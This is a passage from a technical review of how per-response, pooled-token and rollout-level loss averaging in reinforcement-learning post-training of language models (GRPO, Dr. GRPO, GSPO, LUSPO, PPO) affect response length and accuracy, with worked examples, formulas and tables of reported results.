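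The proposed explanation for the reversal relies on two length statistics. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses varied more in length relative to their mean, which makes the unequal token weights of per-response averaging more harmful. Qwen3-1.7B had a larger gap between the lengths of wrong and right answers, which makes sign-length coupling worse. The first point agrees with the drift formulas, in which length bias grows with the relative spread of lengths. But the two models also differ in size, earlier training and token limit, so comparing them isn't enough to show that the length statistics caused the reversal.

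### Centring the advantages by token

Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SPO++*, found the same imbalance in a method without groups. Single-stream Policy Optimization, or SPO, samples one completion per question and uses a stored record of past successes and failures as the baseline. The program then subtracts the batch's mean advantage, counting each completion once, and divides by the standard deviation. If the loss averages over tokens, the advantages that sum to zero over completions generally don't sum to zero over tokens. For a batch with centred advantages $\tilde{A}_i$, lengths $L_i$ and mean length $\bar{L}$, the mean advantage per token is

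$$\frac{\sum_i L_i \tilde{A}_i}{\sum_i L_i} = \frac{\text{Cov}(L, \tilde{A})}{\bar{L}}.$$

The formula also applies to a GRPO group. In the example with right answers of 250 tokens and wrong ones of 750, the covariance is −250 and the mean length is 500, which again gives −0.5. The covariance form holds even when rewards aren't binary, and the imbalance vanishes only if length and advantage are uncorrelated.

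*SPO++* keeps the token weights equal and changes the advantages. It weights each completion by its length when it computes the mean and standard deviation. Before division by the standard deviation, the example's advantages of +1 and −1 become +1.5 and −0.5, which sum to zero over all tokens because 250 × 1.5 equals 750 × 0.5. The length-weighted mean is the same noise-reducing baseline that Zhou and colleagues derived.

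Ruan and colleagues present their change and Balanced Aggregation as separate design choices that can be combined. For a single question with right-or-wrong rewards, though, the two produce the same update apart from its overall size, because both give every right token the same weight, give every wrong token the same weight and balance the two totals. In the example, each right token counts three times as much as each wrong one under either method. This supports reading Balanced Aggregation as a way to reduce noise in pooled-token averaging.

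Ruan and colleagues tested token centring directly for only ten training steps, using Qwen3.5-0.8B and three random seeds on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based environment. Weighting by tokens instead of completions raised a composite score for early learning by 10.7 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 4.0. They note that this changed both the centring and the scaling, so the result doesn't separate their effects. *SPO++* also outperformed SPO in the longer comparisons, by more on ALFWorld than on mathematics with a Python tool, but those runs changed the stored baseline and a limit on negative updates as well.

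### Long failures in agent training

Language-model agents that edit code or search the web produce outputs of especially uneven length. One attempt at a task, called a rollout, involves many separate calls to the model. In *Agent Lightning v1.0*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train such agents through the same software that runs them in ordinary use. A rollout can then reach the training program in several pieces, for example because the software summarised the earlier conversation or started a second agent. Their coding rollouts averaged 2.4 pieces.

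If the program averages within each piece and then over pieces, a rollout gets more weight just because it is split into more pieces. Pooling avoids this because it ignores the boundaries between pieces. But He, Zhang and colleagues found that many long failed samples in one batch could make pooled-token training unstable in its later stages. They instead chose a rollout-level mean, which averages over all the tokens in each rollout and then over rollouts. slime, another open-source training framework, also implements this method.

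Their worked example has three rollouts. The first has pieces of 50 and 100 tokens, the second has three pieces of 30, and the third has one piece of 40. The table gives each rollout's share of the total token weight.

| Averaging rule | 150 tokens, two pieces | 90 tokens, three pieces | 40 tokens, one piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean per piece, then over pieces | 33% | 50% | 17% |
| Pooled-token | 54% | 32% | 14% |
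| Rollout-level mean | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The rollout-level mean is per-response averaging with the whole rollout as the response. Each token has weight 1/450 in the longest rollout and 1/120 in the shortest, so long failures get a smaller penalty per token. The rollout-level mean solves the problem of arbitrary pieces and limits the influence of long failures, but it brings back the length bias that pooling was meant to remove.

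Qwen3.5-9B reached a best validation score of 33.1% on coding tasks with pooling and 38.2% with the rollout-level mean. Both runs computed advantages per rollout. A third run, with pooling and advantages computed per piece, reached 35.0%. If the validation set was the full test split of about 400 tasks, the 5.1-point gap between the first two runs is about 20 tasks. This suggests that the rollout-level mean works better, but the choice of the best checkpoint could explain part of the gap. The trained model later improved from 41.8% to 56.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, but there was no matching run with pooling.

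Entropy grew more slowly with the rollout-level mean than with pooling. This seems to contradict *DAPO*, where averaging within each response coincided with rising entropy. Both results can be true, because per-response averaging may under-penalise long stretches of gibberish, while pooling may let long failures dominate the update and push probability away from whatever the model wrote. Rising entropy therefore doesn't show which averaging rule caused it.

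In agent training, the name of an averaging rule is also less informative, because a "sequence" can be a single turn instead of a whole attempt. *ARLArena*, for example, cuts each attempt into single turns before training. Under per-response averaging, a failed attempt of twenty short turns would have twenty times the total weight of a failed attempt with one turn. The penalty per token would shrink as a turn got longer, but not as an attempt gained more turns.

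### Which rule spreads the penalty thinly

Per-response averaging, not pooled-token averaging, spreads the penalty on long wrong answers thinly. In the four-completion table above, per-response averaging gives each token in the 1,000-token wrong answer a weight of 1/4000, a fifth of the weight of each token in the 200-token wrong answer. Pooling gives every token a weight of 1/1600, so the longer answer's penalty is five times as large in total and the same per token. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reverses this and attributes the thin penalty to pooling.

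An earlier chapter of the guide correctly explains that *DAPO*'s token-level loss stops long responses from diluting their own signal. Verma notices the apparent contradiction and suggests that "token-level loss" and the library setting token-mean may refer to different calculations. But the guide's code for token-mean adds up the token losses and divides by the number of tokens, which is *DAPO*'s formula applied to the whole batch instead of one group.

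The mistake also undermines the guide's advice to switch to per-response averaging, which may make the length curve look better only because the model learns less from its long correct solutions. Suppose half of the right answers to a question have 100 tokens and half have 800, while every wrong answer has 300. In the simplified model, pooling lengthens the average response, because right answers are longer on average and training makes them more common. Per-response averaging initially shortens it, because each token in an 800-token right answer has only an eighth of the weight of one in a 100-token right answer.

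### Defaults and recent recipes

Pooled-token averaging is now common in libraries and papers. Huang and colleagues describe it as the default in verl, the library they and *DAPO* used. *ARLArena*, which also builds on verl, gives the pooled formula for almost every method it compares, including GSPO.

The reasons for averaging over all tokens have changed little since *DAPO*. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to choose between almost no reasoning, brief reasoning and long reasoning before it answers. They rejected per-response averaging because it would give tokens in the long mode weaker gradients, hindering learning in the mode meant for the hardest problems. The model's average response on MATH500 fell from 4,796 to 2,811 tokens, but this drop can't be attributed to the averaging rule because they also gave a higher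 reward for short correct answers and capped the length of the two shorter modes.

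## Experiments that changed the averaging rule

A direct test of the length bias would train the same model twice, changing only the divisor, and track the lengths of right and wrong answers to the same questions. It would also repeat each run with different random seeds, because chance alone can make answer lengths differ between runs. No comparison covered here meets all these conditions. Several change another part of the loss along with the divisor, and most report either accuracy or a single length curve that combines right and wrong answers.

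### GRPO against Dr. GRPO

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO. Both runs used questions from MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems. During training, the researchers tested both models on AIME 2024, AMC, MATH500 and two other sets of mathematics problems.

The two runs diverged once the reward was improving more slowly. Responses kept getting longer under GRPO, but Dr. GRPO limited this growth. Dr. GRPO's wrong answers to the test problems were also much shorter than GRPO's.

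The result for wrong answers is more useful because it tests what the bias predicts. Liu and colleagues report that Dr. GRPO maintained accuracy, so the two models probably failed on similar questions. GRPO's wrong answers are therefore less likely to have been longer only because the questions it still got wrong were harder. But Liu and colleagues show the lengths only as plotted curves, and do not report the size of the gap or the spread over repeated runs.

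The main weakness of the Dr. GRPO experiment is that it removes the division by the standard deviation as well as the division by length. Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each question counts. Relative to a question the model solves half the time, one it solves 5% of the time counts about 2.3 times as much under GRPO as under Dr. GRPO. If long solutions earn more reward on hard questions, this extra weight could lengthen responses even without the length divisor.

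In the Countdown runs of *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, answers lengthened more slowly early in training when the loss did not divide by the standard deviation. Part of the gap between GRPO and Dr. GRPO may therefore come from that division. To separate its effect from that of the length divisor, one would also need a run that removes only the length divisor and a run that removes only the standard deviation.

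Liu and colleagues ran a second comparison on Llama-3.2-3B. Reinforcement learning barely improved the original model, but it worked much better after they continued the model's pretraining on mathematical text. Accuracy and response length then rose together under GRPO. Dr. GRPO restrained the growth in length, so at least some of that growth depended on the loss. Like the first comparison, this one doesn't show which of the two normalisations was responsible.

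"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training: A Critical Perspective" reports its best accuracy result, 43.3% on AIME 2024, for Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with Dr. GRPO. It reports no matching GRPO run, so this result doesn't show whether changing the averaging rule affected accuracy.

### Per-response against pooled-token averaging

An appendix to *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* gives a cleaner comparison, using models trained on the *DAPO* mathematics problems with per-response averaging and with pooled-token averaging, which the paper calls Sample Avg and Token Avg. Both versions divided advantages by the standard deviation and discarded groups with identical rewards. Each batch of 64 questions, with 16 responses per question, gave only one update, so clipping had no effect.

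The effect of the averaging rule depended on the model. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base, per-response averaging left wrong answers much longer than right ones, and accuracy was poor compared with the other methods. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the averaging rule made little difference to accuracy. A third method, DRPO, also did badly on the Qwen model, with the same large gap in length between wrong and right answers. DRPO uses a different objective but also averages over the tokens of each response, which suggests that dividing by response length contributed to both failures.

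The paper bases its explanation on how much answers to the same question varied in length, measured as the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) over the first ten training steps of the pooled-token runs.

| Model | Variation among answers to one question | Variation between questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 1.10 | 0.45 |
| Distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model | 0.45 | 0.50 |

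In the simplified model, length drift depends only on how much length varies among answers to the same question. If lengths follow a log-normal distribution, the factor $\mathbb{E}[L]\,\mathbb{E}[1/L]-1$ equals the square of the coefficient of variation. This is about 1.21 for the Qwen model and 0.20 for the distilled one, so the Qwen model should drift about six times as fast. This calculation is new, and it is rough because the paper measured variation over right and wrong answers together, but it agrees with where the gap appeared.

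The paper attributes the poor result to unstable updates caused by very unequal token weights. This is hard to reconcile with the variance estimates of He, Luo and colleagues, in which dividing by length reduces relative noise. But if per-response averaging did make training unstable for some other reason, that could also explain the gap. A model that learns less may keep more of the base model's rambling failures, in which case its wrong answers would be long because training had changed it too little.

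Apart from the spread of their answers, the two models differed in token limit and numerical precision, and one had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. A later version of the paper concentrates on Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B-Base and the distilled model, so the clearest example of the gap comes from a model outside that version's main analysis.

### Changing which answers enter the update

The same paper reports an attempt to reproduce Group Filtered Policy Optimization (GFPO), a method intended to shorten responses. GFPO samples a large group of answers and trains only on the shortest, in this case 8 out of 16. The original work on GFPO reported shorter responses, but in this attempt, with both models, responses to training questions became longer than in the *DAPO* baseline, particularly late in training. The effect was stronger on validation questions.

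The paper suggests that GFPO also discards the long wrong answers, so training penalises only the short ones. This amounts to an extreme version of per-response averaging, with the tokens of long answers given a weight of zero instead of a small weight. Long right answers lose their reward too, so the effect on the overall average could have gone either way. The paper describes GFPO as using the standard GRPO objective, so the run may also have divided by length, which the baseline did not.

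*R²PO* changes the sampling in another way, by adding a small output layer that makes the training samples more varied. It discards the layer after training. Its loss still divides by each response's length, yet the paper reports less length bias than with plain GRPO. So the sampling method can also affect the length gap between wrong and right answers. However, the effect in the plain GRPO run was small, since wrong answers to the 100 GSM8K questions were only 5% longer after training than before.

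### Training on only right or only wrong answers

The Countdown experiment of Samineni and colleagues is hard to interpret because their code may not have matched their formula. They attribute the growth of wrong answers partly to scaling by length, and their GRPO formula divides by each answer's length. But they trained with verl, which according to Huang and colleagues averages over pooled tokens by default, so their code did not do this division unless they changed the setting.

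Wrong answers also grew longer under the simpler method, which gives right and wrong answers a fixed weight of 0.5 each. The paper's formula for this method's gradient has no length divisor. If the code matched the formula, penalising wrong answers can lengthen them even without per-response averaging. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the divisor's effect.

They also trained a model only on wrong answers. It solved none of the Countdown puzzles, though the same method reached 76% on GSM8K, close to GRPO's 78%. They don't report the length of the model's answers, which would have helped show how training on wrong answers alone affects length.

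In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models* (also titled *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models*), Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model with both standard GRPO and the unbiased loss of Liu and colleagues. They used about 40,000 mathematics questions and a token limit of 8,192. With each loss, they computed advantages for the whole group as usual, then removed either the right or the wrong answers before the update, in separate runs.

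Mu and colleagues tested each model with a limit of 32,768 tokens and again with a limit of 8,192. They didn't publish response lengths, but the loss of accuracy under the lower limit indicates how often the model needed a long response to reach the right answer.

| Training answers and loss | AIME 2024 accuracy | Points lost at 8,192 tokens | AMC accuracy | Points lost at 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
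| Wrong only, GRPO | 34.95 | 5.26 | 68.77 | 4.76 |
| Wrong only, unbiased loss | 33.18 | 4.90 | 68.34 | 4.24 |
| Right only, GRPO | 34.01 | 3.75 | 69.48 | 2.41 |
| Right only, unbiased loss | 33.65 | 3.70 | 68.73 | 2.56 |

The length bias should make a model trained only on wrong answers more dependent on long responses. Removing the bias reduced the loss of accuracy, as predicted, by 0.36 points on AIME and 0.52 on AMC, but changes of this size could arise by chance. When Mu and colleagues evaluated a similar model four times, with 64 attempts per question each time, its scores varied by up to 0.78 points on AIME and 0.47 on AMC. For the models trained only on right answers, the changes on the two benchmarks were even smaller and in opposite directions.

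A larger difference remained between training on wrong answers and training on right answers. With GRPO, the models trained on wrong answers lost 1.51 points more on AIME and 2.35 points more on AMC under the lower limit than those trained on right answers. With the unbiased loss, the differences were 1.20 and 1.68 points. By this measure, about three quarters of the difference was unrelated to the length bias. However, the measure counts only questions that the model can answer correctly, so it misses the length of wrong answers, which matters most here.

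### GSPO, where responses became shorter

GSPO is the hardest case for the claim that dividing by length makes responses grow. It was developed for stability, especially in mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Its probability ratio covers the whole response:

$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i\mid q)}\right)^{1/|o_i|}$$

The objective then averages the clipped product of $s_i$ and the advantage over the responses in a group. It contains no separate average over tokens, but the exponent $1/|o_i|$ has the same effect. Ignoring clipping, the gradient is

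$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_i s_i\,\frac{\hat{A}_i}{|o_i|}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_i\mid q).$$

On the first update after sampling, every $s_i$ is 1, so the gradient is exactly that of GRPO with per-response averaging. Any difference between the two methods must come from later updates on the same batch, when the ratios differ from 1 and clipping takes effect.

*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a vision-language model, separately with GRPO and GSPO under otherwise the same settings. Responses grew under GRPO and shrank steadily under GSPO. If both losses divide by length, that division alone can't determine whether responses get longer or shorter.

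### Clipping as an explanation

The paper's explanation is that uneven clipping limits let right answers dominate the GSPO update. With its settings, a right answer stops contributing when $s_i$ rises above 1.0025, and a wrong one when $s_i$ falls below 0.998, so wrong answers reach their limit after a smaller change. The remaining right answers favour short responses because the loss still divides by length.

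The four-completion example shows how this could work. With all four answers in the update, per-response averaging reduced the mean length from 250 tokens to 242. If clipping removed both wrong answers, the same amount of training would reduce it to 234. With a constant divisor of 250, the mean would stay at 250 tokens, even without the wrong answers. So the explanation depends on both the clipping imbalance and the length divisor.

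The size of the imbalance is uncertain, because the paper doesn't report how many right and wrong answers its runs clipped. The limits on $s_i$ also affect long and short answers differently. Since $s_i$ measures the average change per token, a wrong answer of 100 tokens reaches the lower limit when its total probability has fallen by 18%, while one of 400 tokens reaches it only after a fall of 55%. The paper's explanation omits this effect.

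It is also unclear how closely the two runs matched. The paper gives only one pair of clipping limits, which are about a hundredth of the usual width for GRPO's token ratios. If the GRPO run used these limits, it clipped far more tokens than usual. If it used the usual limits, the runs differed in clipping width as well as ratio type. Most of the paper's training used verl, so the GRPO run may have used pooled-token averaging. If so, the two losses had different length divisors, which would make the contrast between them less surprising.

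Repeated updates can shorten responses under another averaging rule too. Before its main experiments, *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* used *DAPO*'s default batch sizes, with 512 questions per batch and 32 per update. Response length and validation accuracy fell during training. With 64 questions per batch and a single update, length rose and accuracy remained stable. The paper links the decline to a growing mismatch between the token probabilities computed by the sampling and training software. Shorter responses in a run with many updates per batch may therefore have a cause other than the combination of clipping and length division.

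### Changing the data and removing the divisor

The training questions affected response length as strongly as the choice between GRPO and GSPO. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* found that the vision-language model's responses shrank under GSPO when the training set contained only visual science questions, but grew when it also included mathematics problems. The science questions came from ViRL39K, a set of about 39,000 questions, and the mathematics problems came from *DAPO* and were each paired with a blank image.

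The collapse in length did not clearly harm accuracy. GSPO averaged 43.6% over six visual reasoning benchmarks both when responses shrank and when they grew. At least on these benchmarks, this conflicts with the paper's claim that short responses severely restricted the model's reasoning.

The paper's own method, LUSPO, multiplies each response's GSPO loss by its length. This cancels the $1/|o_i|$ in the gradient and leaves a plain sum over tokens, which has the same relative weights as a constant divisor. Wang and colleagues list the corresponding rule for token-based losses as seq-mean-token-sum. Comparing GSPO with LUSPO isolates the effect of the divisor better than comparing GRPO with Dr. GRPO, because GSPO and LUSPO both divide by the standard deviation and clip whole responses.

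Removing the divisor made responses longer. The table gives mean lengths on the validation set and average benchmark scores.

| Model | Length, GSPO | Length, LUSPO | Accuracy, GSPO | Accuracy, LUSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 2,611 | 3,940 | 37.3% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 6,757 | 11,014 | 68.0% | 80.0% |

The first row averages accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks, and the second over AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. For the vision-language model, the average score rose from 43.6% to 45.6% with the science questions alone and from 43.6% to 45.9% with the mathematics problems added. LUSPO also kept that model's responses from collapsing when training used only the science questions.

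These gains are less uniform than the paper suggests. It lists a 0.7-point improvement over GSPO on DynaMath, a visual mathematics benchmark, but the scores in the same table are 25.9% for GSPO and 24.6% for LUSPO, a loss of 1.3 points. The largest gain, 17.1 points on AIME 2025, corresponds to about five of that test's 30 problems.

LUSPO produced longer responses, whereas Liu and colleagues found that removing the divisor restrained growth. The difference may arise because dividing by length also weakens the reward for long right answers, which tends to lower average length. This effect should matter more if right answers dominate the GSPO update, or if the hardest questions need long solutions. Separate length curves for right and wrong answers would test this explanation, but the LUSPO paper reports only the overall average.

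The reward could also have contributed. Besides correctness, it included a bonus of 0.5 for following the required format and a penalty for responses close to the token limit. A response that ran out of tokens could lose both the format bonus and the credit for a right answer. Both loss functions used the same reward, but changing the loss weighting can change how a model responds to it.

### How large the effect is

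The evidence that per-response averaging lengthens answers is most consistent for wrong answers. It coincided with longer wrong answers in the Qwen2.5-1.5B run of Liu and colleagues, and with a large gap in length between wrong and right answers in Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Neither comparison gives the size of the effect in tokens. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards may explain part of the effect in the Qwen2.5-1.5B run, and the gap in Qwen3-1.7B-Base may have arisen because the model learned poorly.

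Changing the averaging rule does not shift average length in a consistent direction. Removing the length divisor restrained growth in Liu and colleagues' experiments, but LUSPO's responses were 51% longer than GSPO's for one model and 63% longer for the other. In the simplified model, average length can also change in either direction.

Most of the measured effects on accuracy are small. *DAPO* gained one point from pooling its tokens, and in the runs of He, Luo and colleagues, per-response averaging and a constant divisor scored within a point of each other on mathematics. In the tests of Mu and colleagues, the unbiased loss changed the eight scores by less than two points and lowered seven of them. LUSPO's 12-point gain on the two AIME tests is the exception. Most of these comparisons used one training run per setting, so differences of a point or two could easily change in a repeat run.

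*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) offers the strongest evidence against the averaging rule having a large, lasting effect on accuracy. It used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how performance grows with computing power, and extended one run of an 8-billion-parameter model to 100,000 GPU-hours. The averaging rule, normalisation and the order of training questions mainly changed how efficiently a run approached its final level of performance, while some other choices changed the level itself.

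The averaging rule may still have a substantial effect on length. A rule that produces unnecessary text could use more computation to reach the same accuracy. That would be a loss of efficiency in the paper's sense, consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding that Dr. GRPO saved tokens without lowering accuracy. A single short run can't show whether a rule learns more slowly or has a lower maximum accuracy, because either would give it a lower score when training stops.

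## Other reasons responses grow longer in training

Per-response averaging is only one possible explanation for responses growing longer during training, or for wrong answers being longer than right ones. Longer reasoning may earn more reward, hard questions may lead to both longer responses and more errors, and responses cut off by the token limit may be marked wrong. PPO's value model, clipping and learned reward models can also favour longer responses. Changing the averaging rule would not fully remove any of these causes, though it can strengthen or weaken some of them.

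### Longer reasoning that earns more reward

If checking a result makes an answer more likely to be right, training on the true policy gradient makes checks more common, and answers get longer. With a constant divisor, the average length for a question should rise if its right answers are longer on average than its wrong ones. Useful checks can still lengthen answers even though wrong answers are usually longer in practice, because a few very long failures can hide the benefit of a check.

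Suppose a model answers a question in 100 tokens 45% of the time, and half of these answers are right. Another 45% of the time it adds a check, for a total of 400 tokens, and 80% of these answers are right. The remaining 10% of answers loop for 4,000 tokens and are all wrong. Right answers average 285 tokens and wrong ones 1,105, so training with a constant divisor at first shortens the average answer, mainly by removing loops. If the other two kinds of answer are still equally common once the loops are gone, right answers still average 285 tokens, but wrong ones average only 186. Length then rises until nearly every answer includes the check.

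Response length may therefore fall before it rises with accuracy, and it should level off once longer responses no longer increase reward. Fatemi and colleagues note that training on mathematics often shortens responses at first, with no loss of accuracy. The simplified model predicts no initial fall in this example under per-response averaging, because the tokens in the loops have so little weight.

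Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, tested how answer length relates to accuracy on individual questions. They sampled ten answers per question from two 1.5-billion-parameter models, DeepScaler and a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and ranked the answers to each question by length. On MATH, accuracy peaked at the second-shortest answer for the distilled model and at the shortest for DeepScaler. On GSM8K, it peaked at the fourth-shortest and the second-shortest, respectively. The shortest answers were sometimes less accurate than slightly longer ones, but accuracy declined well before the longest answers.

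This doesn't measure the value of a deliberate check, because attempts also get longer when they are going badly. Both models had also already learned to reason at length, so even their shortest answers may include steps that a base model would have to learn.

*Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes reinforcement learning on a trillion-parameter model, makes the stronger claim that GRPO with a token-level loss inherently encourages longer responses, because the gradient grows with the length of the sequence. But with equal token weights, length increases the downward push on wrong answers as well as the upward push on right ones, so longer text gains overall only if it is right more often than shorter text. Whether it is depends on the model and the questions.

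No averaging rule removes this cause, though per-response averaging can weaken it, which may be why responses grew longer with LUSPO.

### Hard questions draw longer text and more errors

Pooling questions can raise the average length of wrong answers during training, as an earlier example showed. It can also make wrong answers look longer than right ones before training begins, even if length and correctness are unrelated within each question. Suppose a model answers an easy question and a hard one 100 times each. Every answer to the easy question has 300 tokens and every answer to the hard one has 1,500, whether right or wrong.

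| Stage | Easy attempts right | Hard attempts right | Mean length, right | Mean length, wrong | Mean length, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90 | 20 | 518 | 1,367 | 900 |
| After training | 100 | 40 | 643 | 1,500 | 900 |

Wrong answers are more than twice as long as right ones from the start. Dividing by length can't produce this gap, because all answers to the same question are equally long. After training, the average lengths of right and wrong answers have both risen, although the model still writes exactly 300 tokens for the easy question and 1,500 for the hard one. The averages rise because the wrong answers no longer include any attempts at the easy question, and more of the right answers are to the hard one.

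The overall average length stays flat as long as each question appears equally often. If the trainer drops groups in which every answer is right, the easy question disappears from the batch and the average jumps to 1,500 tokens. Replacing simple problems with harder ones also makes responses longer, even before the model learns anything. *Ring-Zero* found that a model could solve 67.6% of the problems in its mathematics data within 4,000 tokens, but that training didn't benefit from keeping this natural mix.

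Su and colleagues found evidence that difficulty itself makes responses longer. DeepScaler averaged 1,691 tokens on MATH questions that both models solved in all ten attempts, and 2,833 on questions that only DeepScaler solved every time. All of these DeepScaler answers were right, so errors can't explain the extra length.

But difficulty doesn't fully explain why wrong answers are longer than right ones. *ShorterBetter* (2025) took 150 problems from five benchmarks, sampled ten answers to each from distilled models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and kept only the problems with both right and wrong answers. On the same problem, wrong answers were longer by an average of 5,541 tokens for the smaller model and 5,910 for the larger one. These models had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's answers, without a policy-gradient loss, so a large gap can occur without per-response averaging in a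 model's own training.

Changing the averaging rule would not remove the effect of question difficulty on response length. Comparing the lengths of right and wrong answers to the same question controls for that effect.

### Answers cut off at the token limit

The checker marks truncated answers wrong, so almost all answers that reach the length limit count as wrong. Suppose 10% of answers hit a limit of 8,000 tokens, while the rest average 2,000 tokens and are right 60% of the time regardless of length. Right answers then average 2,000 tokens and wrong ones about 3,300.

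Truncation probably affected the measurements of Su and colleagues, who set a limit of about 8,000 tokens. On MATH, wrong answers averaged 6,521 tokens for the distilled model and 6,106 for DeepScaler, compared with 2,907 and 2,460 for right answers. With averages so close to the limit, many wrong answers must have reached it or nearly done so.

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) examined a much higher limit of 32,000 tokens on six mathematics benchmarks. Answers near the limit were almost always wrong. But longer answers were also more likely to be wrong among complete answers that ended well before the limit, so truncation is again only part of the explanation.

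Truncation can explain why wrong answers are longer than right ones, but it is a weaker explanation for why responses grow. Marking overlong answers wrong gives them a negative advantage, which normally makes them rarer. This penalty disappears if the trainer leaves truncated answers out of the loss, as *DAPO* did at one stage. The model can then keep producing responses that repeat themselves until they reach the length limit.

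Raising the limit on response length can also increase the measured length without any learning. An answer that needs 12,000 tokens is cut off and counted as 8,000 under an 8,000-token limit, but is counted in full once the limit is 16,000. The average measured length would then jump in the first batch after the change. This may explain part of the jump in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's response length, though how much would depend on how many answers the old limit had been cutting off.

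A different averaging rule would change how strongly training penalises truncated answers, but the checker would still mark them wrong.

### Negative rewards and PPO's value model

The argument of Fatemi and colleagues that PPO lengthens responses when rewards are negative concerns the average loss. The gradient depends instead on how PPO assigns an advantage to each token, usually through generalised advantage estimation:

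$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \lambda^l\,\delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

$V(s_t)$ is the value model's prediction of the final reward, given the text so far. It is zero once the answer has ended. The reward $r_t$ is zero except at the last token. If $\lambda$ is below 1, changes in the prediction count for less the further ahead they are.

Suppose a problem is too hard for the model to solve, so every answer earns −0.5, but the value model predicts a slightly too high −0.4 at every token. The only nonzero $\delta_t$ is at the last token, where it equals −0.5 + 0.4 = −0.1. The table compares ending the answer at token 100 with continuing past it and ending at token 200. This calculation is new and does not come from Fatemi and colleagues.

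| Setting | Push on ending at token 100 | Push on continuing to token 200 |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.95, plain sum over tokens | −0.1 | −0.0006 |
| λ = 0.95, divided by length | −0.001 | −0.000003 |
| λ = 1, plain sum over tokens | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| λ = 1, divided by length | −0.001 | −0.0005 |

Training discourages stopping more than continuing in every row except the third. So either a $\lambda$ below 1 or division by length is enough to lengthen hopeless answers. This supports the conclusion of Fatemi and colleagues, but the effect depends on an error in the value model, since every entry would be zero if the model correctly predicted −0.5.

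Their theorem assumes that the value model's predictions are wrong in the direction that lengthens responses. They argue that these predictions start near zero and that a penalty on rapid changes keeps them from reaching the true reward. If the predictions do improve, responses should grow while reward stays flat, then grow more slowly.

Fatemi and colleagues' PPO run on four unsolvable problems fits this account. Every answer received the same reward, so the growth can't have come from reasoning that improved the reward. They add that, on solvable problems, a model that keeps writing may sometimes reach a right answer, which training then reinforces. Growth that begins as an artefact of the loss could then start to increase the reward.

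By contrast, when Fatemi and colleagues trained the same model with GRPO on four unsolvable problems, its shortest answers collapsed to fewer than 80 tokens. All the advantages were zero, so only the penalty for drifting from the reference model affected training. The researchers suggest that short answers incur less of this penalty.

PPO shortened responses when the model could solve the training problems at least occasionally. After training on eight MATH problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average response length on MATH500 fell from 4,842 tokens to 1,965, while accuracy fell from 84.2% to 81.0%. Fatemi and colleagues read this as support for their theory, but the true policy gradient would also shorten responses if wrong answers to the training problems were longer than right ones.

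Other PPO experiments show that $\lambda$ alone doesn't determine whether responses get longer or shorter. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) used PPO with $\lambda = 1$, and both response length and benchmark scores increased, so growth doesn't require a $\lambda$ below 1. Its code may have contributed to the growth, because Liu and colleagues found that it divided the loss by response length.

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, observed the opposite with the common setting of $\lambda = 0.95$. Responses became much shorter as soon as training started, and accuracy on AIME problems fell. They had initialised the value model from a reward model that was trained to score complete answers and gave low scores to unfinished ones. The value model's predictions therefore rose as an answer progressed, which made the advantage of early tokens too high. According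 to Yuan and colleagues, this led the language model to favour early tokens and stop sooner.

To fix this, they trained the value model in advance and used $\lambda = 1$ for its training targets, while allowing a lower $\lambda$ for the policy. The AIME score rose from 5.6 with ordinary PPO to 49.0. They attribute the initial fall in accuracy to the shorter responses. If they are right, the fall is evidence that longer reasoning was useful, but inaccurate advantages could also have damaged the model's reasoning directly.

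A constant divisor would remove the part of this effect that comes from dividing by length, but not the part that comes from $\lambda$. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 removes the part due to $\lambda$, though Fatemi and colleagues warn that errors in the value model then add noise in proportion to response length. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) also lists a method that adjusts $\lambda$ to the length of each response. GRPO has no value model, so this effect cannot explain growth in a GRPO run.

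### Clipping whole responses

Some methods use one probability ratio for a whole response and clip it. The log of this ratio is a sum over tokens, so it varies more for longer responses. Mao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Clip Your Sequences Fairly*, measured the log ratio over about 217,000 responses and found a standard deviation of roughly $0.03\sqrt{L}$ for a response of $L$ tokens. A clipping limit that doesn't grow at the same rate will affect short and long responses differently.

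| Method | Limit on the log ratio | Which responses it clips most |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO with one ratio per response | The same for every length | Long |
| GSPO | Proportional to $L$ | Short |
| FSPO | Proportional to $\sqrt{L}$ | Nearly the same at every length |

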